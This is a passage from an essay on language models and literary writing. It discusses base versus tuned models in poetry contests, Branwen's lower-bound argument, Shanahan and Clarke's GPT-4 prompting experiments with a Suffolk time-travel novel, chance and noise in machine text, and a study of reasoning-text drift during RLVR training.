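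The base model's poems were original but ranked low for preference, with a median of 10.5 out of 15. Base models also did worse on a standard set of benchmarks, and often needed a request rewritten as the start of a document. West and Potts kept sampling until they had 20 poems of the right length from each model, so the contests exclude the failures that an ordinary user would have to read.

"Original" didn't always mean strange, either. The winning coffee poem is about brain chemistry ("neurotransmitters go insane"), but the winning sleep poem addresses sleep in a Victorian style, praising "thy receding power". A pastiche of old verse looks fresh beside three or four poems from tuned models that begin with soft darkness falling.

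West and Potts also raised the tuned models' temperature until their next-token choices were at least as uncertain as the base model's. The tuned models' numbers were still less evenly distributed than the base model's, because much of the extra probability went to invalid answers.

### Is the chatbot's manner the model's limit?

Gwern Branwen's *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?* argues that critics judge a tuned chatbot and mistake its limits for those of language models in general. Branwen agrees that the chatbot's prose is awful, with its cheerful tone and constant contrasts. But a bad sample can't prove that a model lacks an ability, since a different prompt might bring it out, so samples give only a lower bound on what the model can do. In Branwen's example, researchers asked ChatGPT for free verse, kept getting rhymes, and concluded that language models can't write poetry. The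 more likely causes were tuning and the way the model splits words into tokens. Branwen also thinks the fiction GPT-3 wrote in June 2020 still reads well, although GPT-4 is far better at programming.

Branwen argues that if a model trained to be boring is no worse than boring, the model underneath must be much better. His point about lower bounds is sound, but a lower bound can't show that the underlying model is much better. It might be only a little better, or just less tidy.

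The author-specific copies of GPT-4o are stronger support, because cheap retraining removed the style that experts disliked. But each copy was trained to imitate a particular novelist, and base models without further training have a more mixed record. West and Potts's base models did better on originality, but Olmo's *New Yorker* endings sprawled.

Branwen wondered whether a new open base model, perhaps with a sampling method that searches for novelty, would suddenly transform literary writing. Anyone can now download large base models, but the writers who get good results from less-tuned models still do so by reading through a lot of bad output.

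### Talking a chatbot out of its manner

Shanahan and Clarke (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Creativity from a Literary Perspective*, made an early and careful attempt to change GPT-4's manner by prompting. Shanahan is an AI researcher and Clarke a literary historian. They imagined a novel about Effie, a servant in sixteenth-century Suffolk who falls asleep in a cupboard and wakes in the twenty-first century. Shanahan acted as a critical mentor while GPT-4 drafted the opening. His requests, slightly condensed, began like this:

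1. Here is the background to the novel. Write the opening paragraph.
2. Try again, starting with a striking image: Effie looking at the gnarled wood of the cupboard door. Don't reveal too much.
3. Use longer sentences, avoid clichés, and gesture at John Banville, with a hint of Henry James.
4. Go one paragraph at a time, and add something a little sinister.
5. Write a fragment of her inner monologue, free-form and natural.
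6. Have the knots in the wood remind her of eddies at the ford. The water is alive and the wood is dead, yet the wood holds the stories.

The request to avoid clichés helped least, and GPT-4 responded with "destiny's hand" and the "ceaseless ebb and flow". Specific images helped more. Shanahan had given GPT-4 a contrast between lively water and a silent wood. After the sixth request and a nudge towards Virginia Woolf, it complicated that contrast by making the water silent and the wood "so full of stories". Even so, Shanahan and Clarke used this material to write the opening paragraph for their next experiment themselves. It begins, "She'd watched a lambing that morning", and is plainer than any of GPT-4's drafts.

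They then put that paragraph inside an invented work of literary criticism, with praise for the novel and a promise to quote its second paragraph in full. This clever prompt gives a tuned model a document to continue, as one would give a base model. But at a temperature of 0.9, GPT-4 still wrote that "the air held a peculiar hum".

In a third experiment, they turned the whole conversation into a transcript between a mentor and an author and had GPT-4 write both parts from there. The mentor asked for a new character, and the author added Margaret, a time traveller from the future, though nobody had asked for a time traveller. Some of the mentor's other advice was vague praise, which is common in real workshops.

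Shanahan and Clarke conclude that sophisticated prompts get sophisticated results. But their single case study has no comparison, so it can't show how much each technique helped, and it used GPT-4, which is now an old model. In the contest to imitate fifty authors, even detailed prompts didn't satisfy the experts. Sorrentino avoids the problem in "Almost Infinite" by asking for many forms and keeping fewer than half.

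A newer attempt shows how easily a current model can change its manner. Smith admires Sheila Heti's "According to Alice" (2023), a story Heti got from a chatbot one sentence at a time, whose narrator claims to have hatched from an egg. Smith spent less than a minute instructing Claude Opus 4.7 to talk like Alice. It described itself as "like a genie except I can't grant wishes", in a breathless, childish voice quite different from an assistant's. She thought it kept too close to the truth to be another Alice, but wondered what a writer might do by tuning such a voice over months. The voice seems alien because of who is narrating, but a good children's author could have written every line.

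### Noise, and who gives it shape

One objection to all this work is that the machine produces noise and a person gives it meaning. An essay from the Institute of Network Cultures (2021) reported complaints that people see coherence in GPT-3's text where there is none.

At a temperature of 1.4, the highest Shanahan and Clarke used, GPT-4 wrote of "Narthex-less flooring" and time "wiled away oblivinging". They compare the passage to *Finnegans Wake*, and hear both "oblivion" and "living" in the last word. But GPT-4 may just have been joining unlikely pieces of words, because the temperature was so high. That would make "oblivinging" alien in its language and probably also in the process that produced it. Neither Ishiguro's Klara nor OpenAI's grieving chatbot is alien in both ways. The critics may well have supplied the double meaning themselves, however. The passage does refer to Eve, serpents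 and a lamb, though the prompt had already mentioned Eve and the lamb. One test would be to give critics the passage with an unrelated prompt, such as one about a bank robbery, and see whether they still found "oblivinging" apt.

Several of the writers would accept much of the objection. Sorrentino describes his job as shaping "wrongness into coherence". Allado-McDowell compares the process to tarot, and told Chan that the oracle is the randomness, not the AI. Writers have long used chance and constraint in this way. In *Lost in the Fields*, Saum-Pascual (2026) discusses a book that the Spanish writer Jorge Carrión made with GPT-2 and GPT-3 and named after a surrealist experiment in automatic writing from 1920. She argues that the surrealists were after one person's unconscious, whereas a language model draws on everybody's text. She worries that people who write with these systems will start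 to write like them.

GPT-2's output wasn't quite "noise", because random words from a dictionary wouldn't have given Sorrentino a disgraced brother who once worked for the company. GPT-2 supplied a plausible character who didn't fit where he appeared. The plausibility came from human writing and the plot from Sorrentino, so the model's own contribution was the poor fit between them, which Sorrentino then fixed.

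The wording of reasoning text can drift away from human writing during training. When RLVR scores only the final answer, the reward doesn't depend on how the model words the steps before it. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen base models this way on school mathematics. In one problem, John has his dog groomed for $100, less 30%, and the model has to work out what he pays. The trained Llama model wrote, "The total cost of the dog is $100," using "the cost of the dog" for the price of the grooming, and still got the right answer. Other models had more trouble guessing answers from the unfinished reasoning of the Llama and Gemma models than from that of versions trained by SFT. This wasn't true for Qwen, which could already do much of the task. Llama and Gemma models from separate training runs also had trouble following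 one another's reasoning, which suggests that each run drifted in its own direction. The drift was mild in models this small. Sullivan and Koller also quote a fragment from GPT-5 that includes "Ear illusions" as a full sentence, and they cite earlier work by Jose, who found that the reasoning of leading models had unreadable stretches and that removing them made the answers worse.

This writing passes the tests of language and process more clearly than anything in *I Am Code*, and no editor shaped it. It is also closer to Move 37, because training rewarded a result without specifying how to reach it. But a voice needs a reader who can follow it, and the unreadable stretches are more like private shorthand. The sentence about the dog is more promising because it uses ordinary words whose meaning has shifted. A patient reader could learn the new meaning, as readers of Yamamoto learn what his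 robots mean by Love (5+7i).
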